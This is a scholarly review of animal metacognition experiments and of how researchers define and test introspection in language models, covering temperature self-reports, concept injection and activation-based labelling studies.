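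Carruthers and Williams (2019), in *Comparative Metacognition*, restate the argument in terms of risk. On their account, the monkey imagines the results of each response before it acts. If the test is hard, it foresees a dull wait without food, and moving on to the next trial feels better by comparison. They explain looking into tubes in much the same way. The monkey is curious about where the food is, and they take this curiosity to be a question directed at the world, not a desire about the monkey's own knowledge.

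Carruthers and Williams argue that a process can monitor or control another without representing it. This is their reply to the objection that something in the monkey must be keeping track of its beliefs if it can tell that two of them are close in strength. Attention, for example, selects among what we see and remember by relevance, but we don't conclude from this that it represents seeing or remembering. By this standard, most of the animal results show control of cognition, which isn't enough for metacognition as psychologists define it in people.

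Capuchin monkeys provide some support for the risk account. They rarely used the decline response in the original tests, in which a guess had a 50% chance of success, and some researchers concluded that they lacked metacognition. Carruthers and a colleague suggested that capuchins might just be less sensitive to risk. When Michael Beran and colleagues later gave them six options, so that a guess would succeed less than 20% of the time, the capuchins began to decline adaptively. The risk account predicts this result, but an animal that monitors its uncertainty would also have more reason to act on it when a guess is less likely to succeed.

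Carruthers and Williams also cite an experiment on people by Toby Nicholson and colleagues, themselves included. The researchers gave autistic and non-autistic adults a decline task modelled on the ones for monkeys, and also asked them to rate their confidence in words. If both tasks depended on the same self-monitoring, people who were good at one should have tended to be good at the other, but the correlation was close to zero. The autistic adults did as well as the others on the decline task and worse on the confidence ratings. The two abilities therefore seem at least partly separate. Carruthers and Williams concede that the decline task could involve a different kind of metacognition, though they see little reason to believe it does.

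The similarity between monkeys and people, which seemed to favour monitoring, could just as well suggest that people don't monitor themselves in these tasks either. People who decline a test say they did so because they felt unsure, but people are often wrong about what caused their own actions. Their uncertainty may have led them to decline before they noticed it, and they may have noticed it only when someone asked them to explain.

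### Who has to prove what

None of these models shows that animals decline tests the way the model does. Cues could explain the behaviour, but to conclude that we shouldn't credit the animal with metacognition, the critics need a rule for choosing between explanations that fit equally well. Crystal and Foote appeal to the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan's canon, which says that researchers shouldn't explain behaviour by a higher psychological process if a lower one would be enough. This puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that an animal has second-order processes. Crystal puts the comparison more neutrally, suggesting that we start with the processes we already have reason to attribute to the animal, such as working memory and associative learning, and ask whether adding metacognition explains anything more.

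Hampton objects that the words "higher" and "lower" may introduce human-centred value judgements into the choice. Metacognition might use the same mechanisms as the rest of cognition, with a mental state as its input instead of a light or a tone. He compares it to secondary reinforcement, in which a token becomes rewarding through its connection with food. Secondary reinforcement depends on primary reinforcement but isn't necessarily more complicated. If metacognition is like that, the canon doesn't clearly favour either explanation.

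The canon can also bias the conclusion, because it favours the simpler process whenever an experiment can't separate the two explanations. If animals do monitor themselves, the canon will give the wrong answer in those cases. And when a result seems to count against the simpler model, critics can often adjust the model to fit. When one monkey declined most often at densities to one side of where the strength model predicted, Crystal and Foote suggested adding a parameter for the monkey's bias. They judged that the adjusted model would still be simpler than metacognition, but they had no common scale for comparing the two. Adding one parameter to fit one monkey is reasonable, but if critics did this for every new result, simplicity would become a weak reason to prefer the cue explanation.

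Crystal and Foote would accept that animals have metacognition if a new experiment produced results that metacognition could explain and low-level models couldn't. They would then reinterpret the older experiments as metacognitive too. Jozefowiez and his colleagues require more. They think the failure of a cue model counts only against that model, since somebody might later build a better one. They won't accept metacognition until someone specifies how it works, in a model that explains the data better than its rivals. Hampton thinks research can proceed without such a model, as it has on learning and perception, which are also hard to define precisely. He would rather find out, one cue at a time, what the animals are responding to.

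## Which cue explanations the animal experiments excluded

Most of the evidence against cue explanations has come from experiments that test one cue at a time, as Hampton recommended. The experimenter removes a cue the animal could have used, then checks whether it still declines tests, looks for information or bets on its answers at the right moments.

### Taking away the chance to learn

A monkey that finds out after every trial whether it was right can learn to avoid the stimuli that leave it without food. Smith, Redford and colleagues tried to prevent this by delaying the feedback (*Dissociating uncertainty responses and reinforcement signals in the comparative study of uncertainty*, 2006). People and two monkeys completed several trials before they learned any results, then received all their rewards and timeouts together. For example, a monkey that got a hard trial wrong and two easy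 ones right would receive two rewards followed by a timeout. The timeout came long after the hard trial, so the monkey had little chance to connect the two. People still declined the hard trials, and so did one of the two monkeys.

In *Beyond stimulus cues and reinforcement signals* (2010), Couchman, Coutinho and colleagues kept the delayed feedback and also moved their monkeys through a series of quite different tasks, so that few cues from one task could help in the next. Le Pelley later reproduced this experiment's key findings with a simulated animal that learned only from rewards. Delayed feedback therefore makes the learning explanation less plausible but doesn't exclude it.

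Transfer tests have a similar limit. Templer's monkeys, which searched for food under cups, kept declining appropriately when the conditions changed, but a slight general tendency to decline could explain some of this. Brown (2015), in *Rhesus monkeys generalize metacognitive responding across perceptual and memory tasks*, used a harder test in six experiments. Monkeys that had learned to decline difficult perceptual tests then took new perceptual tests, followed by memory tests in which the screen's appearance did not indicate difficulty. Transfer to the memory tests was mixed, and Brown called the results "provisional evidence" that monkeys can use a private cue, such as uncertainty, across tasks.

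David Washburn and colleagues weakened a monkey's memory without changing anything the monkey could see, using transcranial magnetic stimulation, in which a magnetic pulse briefly disturbs the brain tissue beneath it. According to *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, the monkey still used the decline response properly, which it could not have done by watching the screen. This is strong evidence that the monkey was not relying on environmental cues, but it comes from a single animal.

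Another way to prevent learning is to give each animal only one trial, as Rosati and Santos did with 120 untrained monkeys in *Spontaneous Metacognition in Rhesus Monkeys* (2016). An experimenter put food in one of two tubes, which formed a V so that a monkey standing at the point could see into both. Monkeys that had watched tended to go straight to the food, while those whose view had been blocked tended to go to the point of the V and look. They could not have learned this during the experiment, but response competition could still explain their behavior.

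### Separating the choice from the test

Response competition requires the animal to have the options to answer and to decline the test at the same time. Templer, Brown and Hampton (2018), in *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events*, prevented this by making monkeys accept the test before they could answer, even though it was already on the screen. The monkeys saw five images one after another, then two of the five together, and had to touch the one that had appeared earlier. They tended to avoid pairs that had been close together in the list, which they also got wrong more often. Nothing in the images themselves showed how far apart they had been.

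Macaques have also made accurate judgments when the choice came entirely before or after the test. The evidence from apes is weaker. Orangutans and gorillas could either look for two grapes under one of several cups or take a single grape for certain. They tended to take the single grape when they lacked information, but only one orangutan and one gorilla still did this when they had to choose before the test. Response competition could explain the others' behaviour.

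Chimpanzees did better when the choice came after the test. They answered on a computer and then, before any feedback, chose whether to walk to a dispenser, which they had to reach in time to collect the food for a correct answer. They set off more often when they had answered correctly, but they could have used their own hesitation as a cue.

### Whether better food reduces looking

In the tube task the animal can look or reach at any moment, so researchers had to test response competition another way, by varying the quality of the food. If an animal that knows the food's location skips looking only because its urge to reach is stronger, better food should make it look even less. Josep Call tested this with apes in 2010 and found that they looked more when the food was better.

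Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024), in *Metacognition in wild Japanese macaques*, repeated the test with ten free-ranging monkeys and four tubes. On obvious trials, the experimenter clearly put the food in one tube. On ambiguous trials, she put her fingers into all four, so the monkey couldn't tell where she had left it. The monkeys looked before choosing on 44% of the obvious trials and 82% of the ambiguous ones. They needed to look on the ambiguous trials, because when they chose without looking they found the food about a quarter of the time, as expected from guessing.

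Better food did not reliably change how often the monkeys looked. On obvious trials, replacing sweet potato or carrot with a peanut changed the rate of looking from 56% to 54% when looking was easy and from 29% to 37% when it took more effort. Two monkeys, Izuna and Gaara, looked less often when the food was a peanut and looking was easy, by 20 and 17 percentage points. But each had only about 20 trials per condition, and neither difference was statistically significant. The experiment could have missed a modest effect in either direction, so it is evidence against response competition but does not rule it out.

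Animals may also enjoy looking at food, in which case they would look more at better food regardless of what they knew. The same researchers tested this by offering macaques a single tube. The monkeys knew it contained food but couldn't reach the food immediately. They looked inside, and did so more for better food. But the monkeys that had most often looked unnecessarily when there were four tubes looked least often when there was one, which is hard to explain if pleasure was the main reason.

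The monkeys' response to effort was less clear. If they had learned only to look on certain trials, extra effort should have affected looking equally in obvious and ambiguous trials. For the group as a whole, it reduced looking in both. Five monkeys looked less only when they already knew where the food was, and the reduction was statistically significant for three of them.

### Seven explanations tested together

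Benjamin Basile, Hampton and three colleagues (2015) tested seven explanations for the looking behaviour with one method, using a touch-screen version of the task. A monkey studied a photograph or a position on the screen, and later could take the memory test immediately or see the answer again first. A monkey that monitored its memory should choose to see the answer again when it had forgotten it.

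The other six explanations required no such monitoring. A monkey could rely on its own behaviour, such as hesitation, or on a response learned by rote. It could look because something unexpected had happened or because no competing response was strong enough. It could have a general habit of searching until it finds food. Or it could keep its body turned towards the right place during the delay and look only when its posture gave no guidance.

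Basile's team found no support for any of the six cue explanations. The monkeys chose to see the answer again when their memory was poor, whether it had faded naturally or the experimenters had weakened it. The team also found limited evidence that the monkeys took account of how easily a memory came to mind.

This is probably the best single case against explanations based on public cues. It doesn't settle the dispute with Crystal and Foote over fading memory traces, because Basile's team concluded that monkeys use the strength of a memory as a cue, much as they might use a light or a tone.

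### Which memory signals monkeys use

If monkeys do consult their memory, they might use more than one kind. Working memory holds a small amount of information in mind for a short time, while familiarity is the sense of having seen something before. Before the test images appear, a monkey can use only its working memory of the sample. Once they appear, it can also use how familiar each one seems.

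Brown, Basile and colleagues used this difference to separate the two signals in *Dissociation of memory signals for metamemory in rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta)* (2019). Eight monkeys could decline a matching test and get one food pellet, or take it for a chance at two. In some sessions they chose before the four test images appeared, and in others while the images were on the screen but didn't yet respond to touch. Either way, the monkeys were more accurate on tests they chose than on tests they had to take. The average advantage was about 1.6 times its standard deviation across monkeys when they chose before the images appeared, and 2.3 times when they could see the images. In a second experiment, eleven monkeys could see the sample again instead of declining, and the advantage was again larger when the test images were visible.

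So the monkeys seem to combine working memory with familiarity. The advantage when they chose first matters most here, for the same reason as in Hampton's 2001 experiment. But this experiment isn't independent of the earlier ones, because all eight monkeys had been trained on Basile's task and had taken part in Brown's transfer tests, and three had also done Templer's task with cups. Several of the strongest results therefore come from one laboratory and partly from the same highly trained animals.

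### Misplaced confidence in monkeys and people

Ferrigno, Bueno and Cantlon (2019), in *A Similar Basis for Judging Confidence in Monkeys and Humans*, question the assumption made so far that evidence of an animal using a cue counts against metacognition. They describe an experiment in which monkeys matched line drawings and bet on their answers. A high bet won three tokens for a correct answer and lost three for an error, while a low bet always won one. Betting high therefore earned more tokens on average only when the monkey had more than a two-thirds chance of being right.

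The researchers then made some drawings black and others light grey, on a white background. The monkeys matched both equally well, but bet high more often on the black ones. The effect was small and held whether the monkeys bet before or after the test. People have a similar illusion. In an experiment by Matthew Rhodes and Alan Castel, people expected to remember words in large print better than words in small print, but remembered both equally well.

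Ferrigno and colleagues argue that the monkeys can't have been relying only on associative learning, because using contrast made their bets worse and lost them tokens. This argument is not fully convincing, because animals can carry a habit into conditions where it no longer helps, and clearer images are usually easier to remember. The same team found that monkeys also bet higher on more complex and more distinctive images, which they did match more accurately.

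Their comparison with people is more persuasive. According to the direct-access account of human confidence, we read the strength of a memory itself, while according to the inferential account, we estimate it from cues such as how easily an answer comes to mind or how clear the print is. Only the inferential account easily explains the font-size illusion. *Knowing Ourselves Together* (Heyes, Bang and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which people judged whether they had seen a face before. Brightening the photographs at test made people less accurate but more confident.

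If people use cues when they judge their own memory, a monkey's use of cues doesn't show whether it has metacognition, since a purely cue-based system would be misled in the same way. Hampton's distinction between public and private is more useful here. How easily a name comes to mind is private, unlike the contrast of a drawing, so a judgment based on ease of recall may be an inference and still depend on privileged access.

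### Disrupting confidence without disrupting the answer

Researchers can also look for separate brain processes that produce the answer and the confidence in it. If the same process produces both, interfering with it should usually affect both. To compare the effects, researchers need a measure of confidence that doesn't rise simply because the task is easy.

The usual measure starts from signal detection theory. When a subject has to tell A from B, its sensitivity is

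d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is how often it answers "A" when A is correct, F is how often it answers "A" when B is correct, and z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. If H is 84% and F is 16%, d′ is about 2. Meta-d′ is the sensitivity that an ideal observer would need for its confidence to separate right from wrong answers as well as the subject's confidence does. The ratio meta-d′/d′, called metacognitive efficiency, is 1 if the subject's confidence uses all the information behind its answers. It is 0 if the subject is no more confident when right than when wrong. A subject with a d′ of 2 and a meta-d′ of 1 has an efficiency of 0.5.

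The ratio doesn't show where the confidence comes from, and cues to difficulty alone can raise it well above zero.

Cai, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement in associating confidence with task performance illustrates metacognitive introspection*, measured monkeys' confidence by how long they were willing to wait for a reward. Each monkey judged which of two pictures had the higher or lower resolution, then had to keep its hand on the chosen picture for an unpredictable time to earn the reward. It could give up whenever it liked. In two monkeys, the researchers applied a single magnetic pulse to area 46d, in the upper outer part of the prefrontal cortex, and compared it with a sham treatment.

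A pulse 100 milliseconds after the pictures appeared lowered metacognitive efficiency in both monkeys. Their accuracy, speed and average waiting time didn't change, but they stopped waiting longer when they were right. A pulse 100 milliseconds after the choice didn't have this effect. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* describes similar results from Kentaro Miyamoto and colleagues, who temporarily inactivated parts of monkeys' frontal cortex. The monkeys remembered as well as before but became worse at judging their memories.

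Under the sham treatment, the monkeys' response times had no relation to how long they then waited. After the early pulse, they waited less when they had answered slowly (r = −0.195). As Cai's team suggests, the monkeys may have fallen back on response time, a behavioural cue, when they lost access to something better. But the correlation is weak, accounting for only about 4% of the variation in waiting time.

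These results are hard to explain if the strength of a response determines both the answer and the confidence, because the pulse changed the confidence but not the answer. However, the pulse could have interrupted the path from that strength to the decision about how long to wait. In that case, the confidence signal would be physically separate from the answer without being a second-order representation of it.

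Cai's team also found reason to doubt that monkeys use one general monitoring process for every task. They tested four monkeys on a perception task and a memory task. On days when the monkeys were more accurate at one task, they tended to be more accurate at the other, but their metacognitive efficiency on the two tasks wasn't correlated. This weakens the argument that a single process is the simplest explanation for all the animal results.

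### The state of the dispute

The December 2024 review *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* concludes that great apes and some macaques can monitor and control some of their cognitive processes. It calls this a consensus, though it says researchers still disagree about whether those processes qualify as metacognition. The review was written by the researchers who ran the experiment with Japanese macaques, and the works it cites for the consensus come largely from people whose own experiments support monitoring. Crystal was still defending the alternative models in 2019. Even so, public cues alone now look like a poor explanation of the best macaque experiments.

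The review's conclusion covers few species. The one study that tested lemurs found no evidence of monitoring. Some capuchins looked into transparent tubes, and into bent ones where they could never have seen the food. The review recommends comparing species using the same methods and doing more work on errors of confidence. It also recommends studying which cues animals use and which of their cognitive systems they can monitor.

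Nasrini, Dove-VanWormer and Hampton (2025), in *Prospective and concurrent metamemory of familiarity and working memory by rhesus monkeys*, have since taken up the question about cognitive systems. They gave six monkeys matching tests with different sets of images. With a set of only four, every image soon becomes familiar, so a monkey needs working memory to know which one it has just seen. With a set of 12,000, the sample is usually the only image in the test that the monkey has seen recently, so familiarity is enough. The researchers degraded the images in the large set to keep accuracy in a similar range, and repeated the experiment with four degraded images to check whether this mattered. Their statistical model implies the following accuracy for a typical monkey:

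| Images | When the monkey chose | Forced tests | Chosen tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four, full colour | Before seeing the test | 64% | 70% |
| Four, full colour | While seeing the test | 62% | 70% |
| 12,000, degraded | Before seeing the test | 65% | 74% |
| 12,000, degraded | While seeing the test | 64% | 78% |
| Four, degraded | Before seeing the test | 64% | 70% |
| Four, degraded | While seeing the test | 63% | 71% |

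Seeing the test helped most with the large set, as expected if monkeys can monitor familiarity once the images appear. This pattern was statistically significant in an analysis of individual trials (p = 0.031), but not in an earlier analysis of each monkey's average scores.

The advantage with four full-colour images is smaller but harder to attribute to public cues, because the monkeys chose whether to take each test before they saw it. The size of the advantage also suggests that they monitored working memory rather poorly. If they declined half the tests, which is within the range the researchers aimed for, they would have got about 58% of the declined tests right, compared with 70% of those they took.

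## What would count as introspection in a language model

The animal dispute was partly about what "metacognition" means. Crystal and Foote could accept that a monkey acts on how strong its memory is and still deny that this is metacognition. Researchers on language models must likewise define introspection before they can test for it, and the same self-report can count as introspection under one proposed definition but not under another. The clearest example is a model's estimate of its own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks its next word.

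### An accurate report with the right cause

Comșa and Shanahan propose what they call a lightweight definition, which sets two conditions for introspection. The self-report must be true of some state or mechanism inside the model, and a causal process must connect that state or mechanism to the report. This excludes Gemini's account of how it wrote the elephant poem, which was most likely an imitation. The definition does not require two properties that philosophers have traditionally attributed to introspection: immediacy (nothing outside the mind comes between a person and their mental state) and privileged access.

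Their best argument for leaving these out is that people may lack them too. Some theories hold that people learn about their own minds much as they learn about other people's. They explain their recent behaviour after the fact, imagine what they would do, or follow an inner monologue. Singh and colleagues count Carruthers among the defenders of this view. If human introspection works like this, it would be odd to demand more of a language model.

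The argument shows that introspection might involve inference, but not that the inference can start from public evidence. Ease of recall is a private cue, whereas the cue in the temperature case was a sentence anyone could read.

After its last layer, a model has a score for every possible next token. Mikhaylovskiy (2026), in *Estimating Text Temperature with Language Models*, gives the standard formula that turns these scores into probabilities:

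p(i) = exp(uᵢ / T) / Σ exp(uⱼ / T)

Here uᵢ is the score of token i, T is the temperature, and the sum runs over all the tokens. Suppose a model has written "Elephants are" and only three words can follow: "large" with a score of 3, "grey" with 2 and "jealous" with 0. The probabilities are then:

| Temperature | "large" | "grey" | "jealous" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88% | 12% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 71% | 26% | 4% |
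| 2 | 55% | 33% | 12% |

The user or developer chooses the temperature, and nothing in the prompt reveals it. Temperature appealed to Comșa and Shanahan because people have no such setting, so a model can't describe its own by copying what people say about theirs. When they asked Gemini Pro 1.0 to estimate its temperature, it usually failed to recognise that it had one. They then asked it to write a short sentence about elephants and use it to judge whether its temperature was high or low. At 0.5, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals, and answered "low" because the sentence was simple and factual. At 1.5, it wrote about hordes stampeding "for love hidden in quivering scents", and answered "high".

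Both answers were right. The temperature affected the style of the sentence, and the model reasoned from that style to its answer. Comșa and Shanahan conclude that this is a minimal but genuine case of introspection. They offer it as an illustration and leave it to later work to determine how often such answers are right.

### More reliable than an outsider

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object with an example about body temperature. An experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature, then wakes them, shows them the thermometer and asks whether they have a fever. The person's temperature causes them to answer accurately, but nobody would call this introspection.

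Song and colleagues instead count a process as introspection if it gives information about the model's internal states more reliably than any process that a third party without special knowledge of the situation could use with the same amount of computation or less. It doesn't have to be infallible. Their best argument is that people want models to introspect because self-reports might replace some outside evaluation, for example of a model's honesty. A self-report has no such advantage if an outside evaluator can read the same sentence and reach the same conclusion.

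The finding that temperature reports follow the style of the text comes from experiments on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each prompt asked for a "factual" sentence, a "crazy" sentence or just a sentence. The subject was elephants, unicorns or murlocs, creatures from World of Warcraft. The researchers ran each of the nine prompts three times at every temperature from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1, for a total of 567 responses per model. Every model nearly always answered "high" after a "crazy" sentence and "low" after a "factual" one, whatever the actual temperature. Three of the four also reported a high temperature more often for sentences about fictional creatures than for sentences about elephants.

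In a second study, the researchers kept the sentences written at temperatures of 0.5 or below and 1.5 or above, up to 324 per model. All four models then read each sentence with a description of what its prompt had asked for, and judged whether the temperature had been low or high. Half of the settings were low and half were high, so guessing would be right about half the time. Neither the models' original self-reports nor these later judgments were better than the random baseline. The self-reports were also no more accurate than other models' judgments, and models judged their own sentences no more accurately than other models' sentences.

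These results undermine the temperature example, but they don't separate the two definitions very well, because most of the reports fail the lightweight definition too. A report that is right no more often than chance isn't reliably accurate, and one that stays "high" whatever the temperature has at best a weak causal link to it. The models were also prompted to judge from the sentence, so the experiment wasn't designed to reveal any other method they might have had.

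A clearer test case would be a model that estimated its temperature well from its own text. Mikhaylovskiy shows that a separate program can do this if it has the model's scores. A model picks low-scoring words more often at high temperatures, so the program looks for the temperature at which the total score of the words in the text equals the total expected at that temperature. Mikhaylovskiy generated ten texts of 200 tokens at each of 25 temperatures. For most models, the estimate was close to the true setting when the program used scores from the model that wrote the text, but it was inaccurate at very low and very high temperatures. At low enough temperatures, different settings produce the same text, so no method could determine from the text which setting was used.

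If a model carried out this calculation on its own sentences, Comșa and Shanahan would presumably call the result introspection. Song and colleagues would not if an outsider could do it with as little computation. But an outsider would need suitable scores, which may not be public even when the text is. Mikhaylovskiy found that models from the same family could often estimate each other's temperatures, while some other pairs did very badly. When a small Gemma model judged text by Qwen3-14B, its estimates had little or no correlation with the true settings.

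Comșa and Shanahan could accept the experimental results and keep their definition. They never claimed that Gemini's estimates were reliable, and they could say that a poor method of introspection is still introspection. They would probably add that the user needn't see the sentence. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a developer can hide this text. A model might answer a question several times in this hidden text, check how far the answers agree, and report only how certain it is. Song and colleagues reject this defence in advance, because a third party could prompt the model for the same kind of text and assess it in the same way.

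The lightweight definition is useful for asking whether a report has any connection to the state it describes, but not for deciding whether the report draws on private information or on public cues, because both kinds of report qualify as introspection under it.

In *Missing the Subject*, the philosopher Daria Zakharova raises a different objection to the temperature case, arguing that genuine introspection leaves no room for error about whose state it is. If you feel an itch, you may be wrong about its cause, but you can't have mistaken someone else's itch for your own. A model that judges its temperature from a sentence could make this kind of mistake, since the sentence would support the same conclusion about any system that had written it.

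Comșa and Shanahan recognise a version of this problem, in which any model could take over another's conversation and continue as if it had written the earlier replies. They tried to reduce the problem by asking for the sentence and the estimate in a single response, but someone could still stop the response after the sentence and have another model write the estimate. Zakharova argues that introspection requires a subject that persists over time, which current models lack. If that is right, none of their reports are introspective, however accurate or well connected to their activations.

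### Lindsey's four criteria

Lindsey finds the definition by Song and colleagues more compelling than the lightweight one, but sets out four criteria of his own. The first is accuracy, which a model fails if it claims knowledge it doesn't have. The second is grounding, which requires a model's description of its state to depend causally on that state, so that a different state would have led to a different description. A model that calls itself a transformer because it learned the phrase in training is accurate but not grounded.

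The third criterion, internality, requires that this causal influence not pass through the model's own output. Suppose a user has tricked a model into breaking its rules, and the model detects this because its earlier replies look strange. Its report would be true but would fail the criterion, because it relies on the text of the conversation. Gemini's temperature estimates also fail this criterion, even when they are correct.

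Lindsey uses a thought experiment to explain why a fourth criterion is needed. An experimenter asks a model what it is thinking about while stimulating it in a way that makes it likely to say "love". The model starts naturally with "I am thinking about", and the stimulation then makes "love" the next word. The report is accurate, depends on the stimulated state and didn't come from reading earlier output, but the model didn't recognize its state until it finished the sentence. Lindsey therefore requires a metacognitive representation, meaning the model must have internally registered that it was in that state before or while reporting it.

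This list is useful because each criterion excludes a specific way of producing a true report without looking inward. The last criterion is the hardest to test, and Lindsey says his experiments don't demonstrate it directly. He looks for indirect evidence by asking the model whether it notices an unexpected thought. Pushing the model towards the word "love" doesn't by itself make it answer "yes", so it needs some further step to get from the altered state to that answer.

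*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) applies all four criteria to a more constrained task. The experimenters alter a model's activations at one position in a text, or leave them alone, and the model reports the position or answers "none". The experimenters know the right answer on each trial, so they can measure accuracy without interpreting a free description. They count correct positions and correct "none" answers separately so that a model can't score well by always claiming a change.

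Ackerman, whose tests of language models follow the animal research, also requires an internal representation. Ackerman's *Introspection in LLMs* defines introspection as the ability to form and use a representation such as "I am moderately certain that I know where the dish is". The model must construct the representation at the time rather than retrieve one stored in training. It must also be able to do so in a single forward pass, which is one run through its layers. Ackerman argues that once the model has produced a token and read it back, it becomes hard to tell whether the model accessed its state directly or inferred it from the text.

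Felix Binder and colleagues proposed a broader definition, under which a model introspects if it can access facts about itself that nobody could derive from its training data alone. Lindsey considers this too weak, because it would include facts that a model learned by reading its own output. He would also call a model's ability to predict its own answers self-modelling, and reserve "introspection" for access to internal states.

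Singh and colleagues require both privileged access and a second-order process.

The three main definitions can be compared on four examples. The verdicts below follow from the definitions, though their proponents don't discuss every example:

| Example | Comșa and Shanahan | Song and colleagues | Lindsey |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model says it is a transformer because it learned this in training | No | No | No |
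| A model correctly infers its temperature from its own sentence | Yes | No, if an outsider could do as well | No |
| A stimulated model completes "I am thinking about" with "love" | Yes | Probably | No |
| A model notices an injected concept before mentioning it | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it represents the state first |

### When activations can be private

Several of these definitions depend on what an outsider could find out about the model. In principle, an outsider can find out everything about its activations, whereas what they can find out about an animal is limited by what researchers can measure in its brain.

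Let x be all the text the model has processed so far, including hidden instructions and the model's own words, and let h be its activations. The model's weights, the parameters it learned in training, stay fixed while it is in use. If each forward pass is also deterministic, the activations are a function of the text:

h = f(x)

Anyone who has the weights, the full text and enough computing power can therefore calculate h. Randomness enters when the model picks a token, but that token then becomes part of x. Rounding can make h vary slightly from run to run, but this matters only if a report depends on those differences.

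The temperature experiments were therefore unlikely to reveal privileged access. Temperature acts on the scores after the last layer, so it can affect later activations only through the words the model picks. If two runs at different temperatures produce the same sentence, the activations afterwards are identical, and a report can't draw on them to tell the runs apart. A model might interpret the text better than an outsider does, but its activations contain no information about the temperature that the text lacks. Its failure to report its temperature is little evidence about whether it can report other things, such as its confidence.

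Anyone with a model's weights, the full text and enough computing power can calculate its activations, so they are private only relative to an outsider who lacks one of these. A claim of privileged access has to specify what the outsider lacks. *In-Context Neurofeedback* says that a model has "strict privileged access" to a quantity if an outsider who knows only the model's input and output texts can't reliably recover it but the model can. This requirement is quite weak, despite its name. The experiments used models with public weights, so an outsider with enough computing power could calculate the same activations.

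In *Introspective Interpretability*, the computer scientist Belinda Li compares a model's explanations of itself with those of a second model that has the same resources for training and answering and can see the first model's inputs and outputs. Li counts the first model as having privileged access if its explanations are more faithful than the second model's. Li wants to exclude models that just simulate themselves and observe the result, since the second model could run the same simulation.

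Song and colleagues limit the outsider's computing power, which captures a real advantage the model has. Once the model has processed a text, it has already computed its activations, and using them in a report takes little more computation. An outsider without those activations has to compute them again or find a shortcut. But an outsider with an exact copy of the model could give the copy the same text and question and get an equally reliable answer with the same amount of computation. Read literally, the definition would then imply that no model can introspect on its ordinary activations. The definition also excludes outsiders with "special knowledge", which may be enough to avoid this problem if owning a copy counts as special knowledge. It probably should count, because we wouldn't say that a person can't introspect just because a perfect duplicate could answer for them.

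The same reasoning applies to comparisons with an input-only baseline. If the model beats the baseline, its reports may draw on its activations, or the baseline may be too weak. A perfect baseline always exists in principle, because someone could compute f(x) and read off the label. When Singh and colleagues require that a label can't be recovered from the input alone, they can only mean that a particular kind of predictor can't recover it, unless someone has altered the activations.

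Concept injection gets around the problem. With an added vector v, the activations become

h′ = f(x) + v

but x doesn't change. Suppose the experimenter adds the vector on half the trials, chosen at random. An outsider who has the text and the weights, but doesn't know which trials are which, can do no better than 50%, however much computing power they have. If a model answers "yes" on a fraction a of the altered trials and a fraction b of the others, its accuracy is

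(a + 1 − b) / 2

Lindsey reports that his best models notice about 20% of the changes under good conditions. If half the trials contained a change, a model that noticed 20% of them and never gave a false alarm would be right 60% of the time. Over enough trials, that would show that its answers depended on the altered activations.

When an experimenter alters a model's activations, the text contains no clue to the change until the altered activations affect the output. If the model starts to write about shouting and then reports a thought about shouting, an outsider could have inferred this from the text. Lindsey therefore counts a detection only if the model reports it before mentioning the concept. The experimenter also has to keep the rest of the text the same. *In-Context Neurofeedback* has the model repeat one fixed sentence while trying to raise a score calculated from its activations.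 However, the scores become part of the prompt, so they can also change the activations on later turns.

Researchers can also change f itself by training the model further. The same text then produces different activations, and an outsider who has only the original weights can't calculate them. But the outsider must not know what the new training contained, or they could use it to predict the model's reports.

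Animal researchers had less need to intervene, because a monkey's memory varied from trial to trial even when the screen looked the same. A language model has the same activations each time it is restarted on the same text, so the experimenter has to change them. The closest counterpart in animal research is Washburn's use of magnetic stimulation to weaken a monkey's memory.

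## Can the answer be read from the prompt alone?

Some tests of self-report ask the model to report on activations that researchers haven't altered. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, by Li Ji-An, Hua-Dong Xiong and colleagues, describes one such test. It is based on neurofeedback, in which people watch a reading of their own brain activity and learn to change it. In the version for language models, each example sentence in the prompt is labeled with a reading of the model's activations, and the model has to label new sentences.

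### Labels made from activations

The sentences describe good and bad behaviour in the first person. In one pair, which Singh and colleagues quote, a parent tells a crying baby "I loved her" or "I hated her". For each sentence, Ji-An's team averaged the activations at one layer over all the tokens, which gave a vector h, and measured how far it lay along a chosen direction w:

a = w · h

A sentence got the label 1 if its value of a was above the median and 0 if it was below, so guessing would be right about half the time.

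The team chose some directions by training a probe to tell the good behaviour from the bad. The others were principal components. The first component is the direction along which activations vary most, and each later one captures as much of the remaining variation as possible. Finding the components doesn't require anyone to rate the sentences, and most of them were largely unrelated to the morality direction.

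The prompt described the label as a score of "the activation of your brain". The more labelled sentences Llama-3.1-8B saw, the better it labelled new ones. It learned the morality direction fastest, and did better on early components than on later ones. A linear classifier with access to the activations did much better than the model. Ji-An's team concluded that models can monitor some of their activations but not most, and that the directions they can report form a "metacognitive space" much smaller than the full activation space. In a related test, the model had to shift its activations towards a label, and the results suggested that it could control somewhere between 32 and 128 dimensions.

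The team points out that the model has access to its activations but not to the dataset's moral ratings. However, like any reader, it can judge whether telling a baby you hate her is bad and label the sentences accordingly. The dolphin experiment had the same problem, since the difficulty of a tone was confounded with its frequency. Principal components look safer because most have no obvious meaning, but even an unnamed one may track something visible, such as sentence length.

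### Conflicts between stored and supplied facts

*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) used labels that seem harder to guess. The researchers gave models questions with a false claim attached. In one prompt, they cited Encyclopaedia Britannica for the claim that Fiat made the Infiniti QX, then asked who made it. The model has learned that the answer is Nissan. It reasons in writing before it answers, and the researchers wanted to know how strongly its activations represented each candidate answer while it reasoned.

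They took the activations at one token and layer and put them into a separate run of the same model, in place of the "x" in "Sure, I'll tell you about x". They did this at several layers of the second run and read what the model wrote each time. The activations scored 1 for Fiat if any of these texts mentioned Fiat, and 0 otherwise. They call the average score over the tokens and layers tested the "belief dominance" of Fiat. A "belief" here is a representation that the question brings about, whether or not the model accepts it as true.

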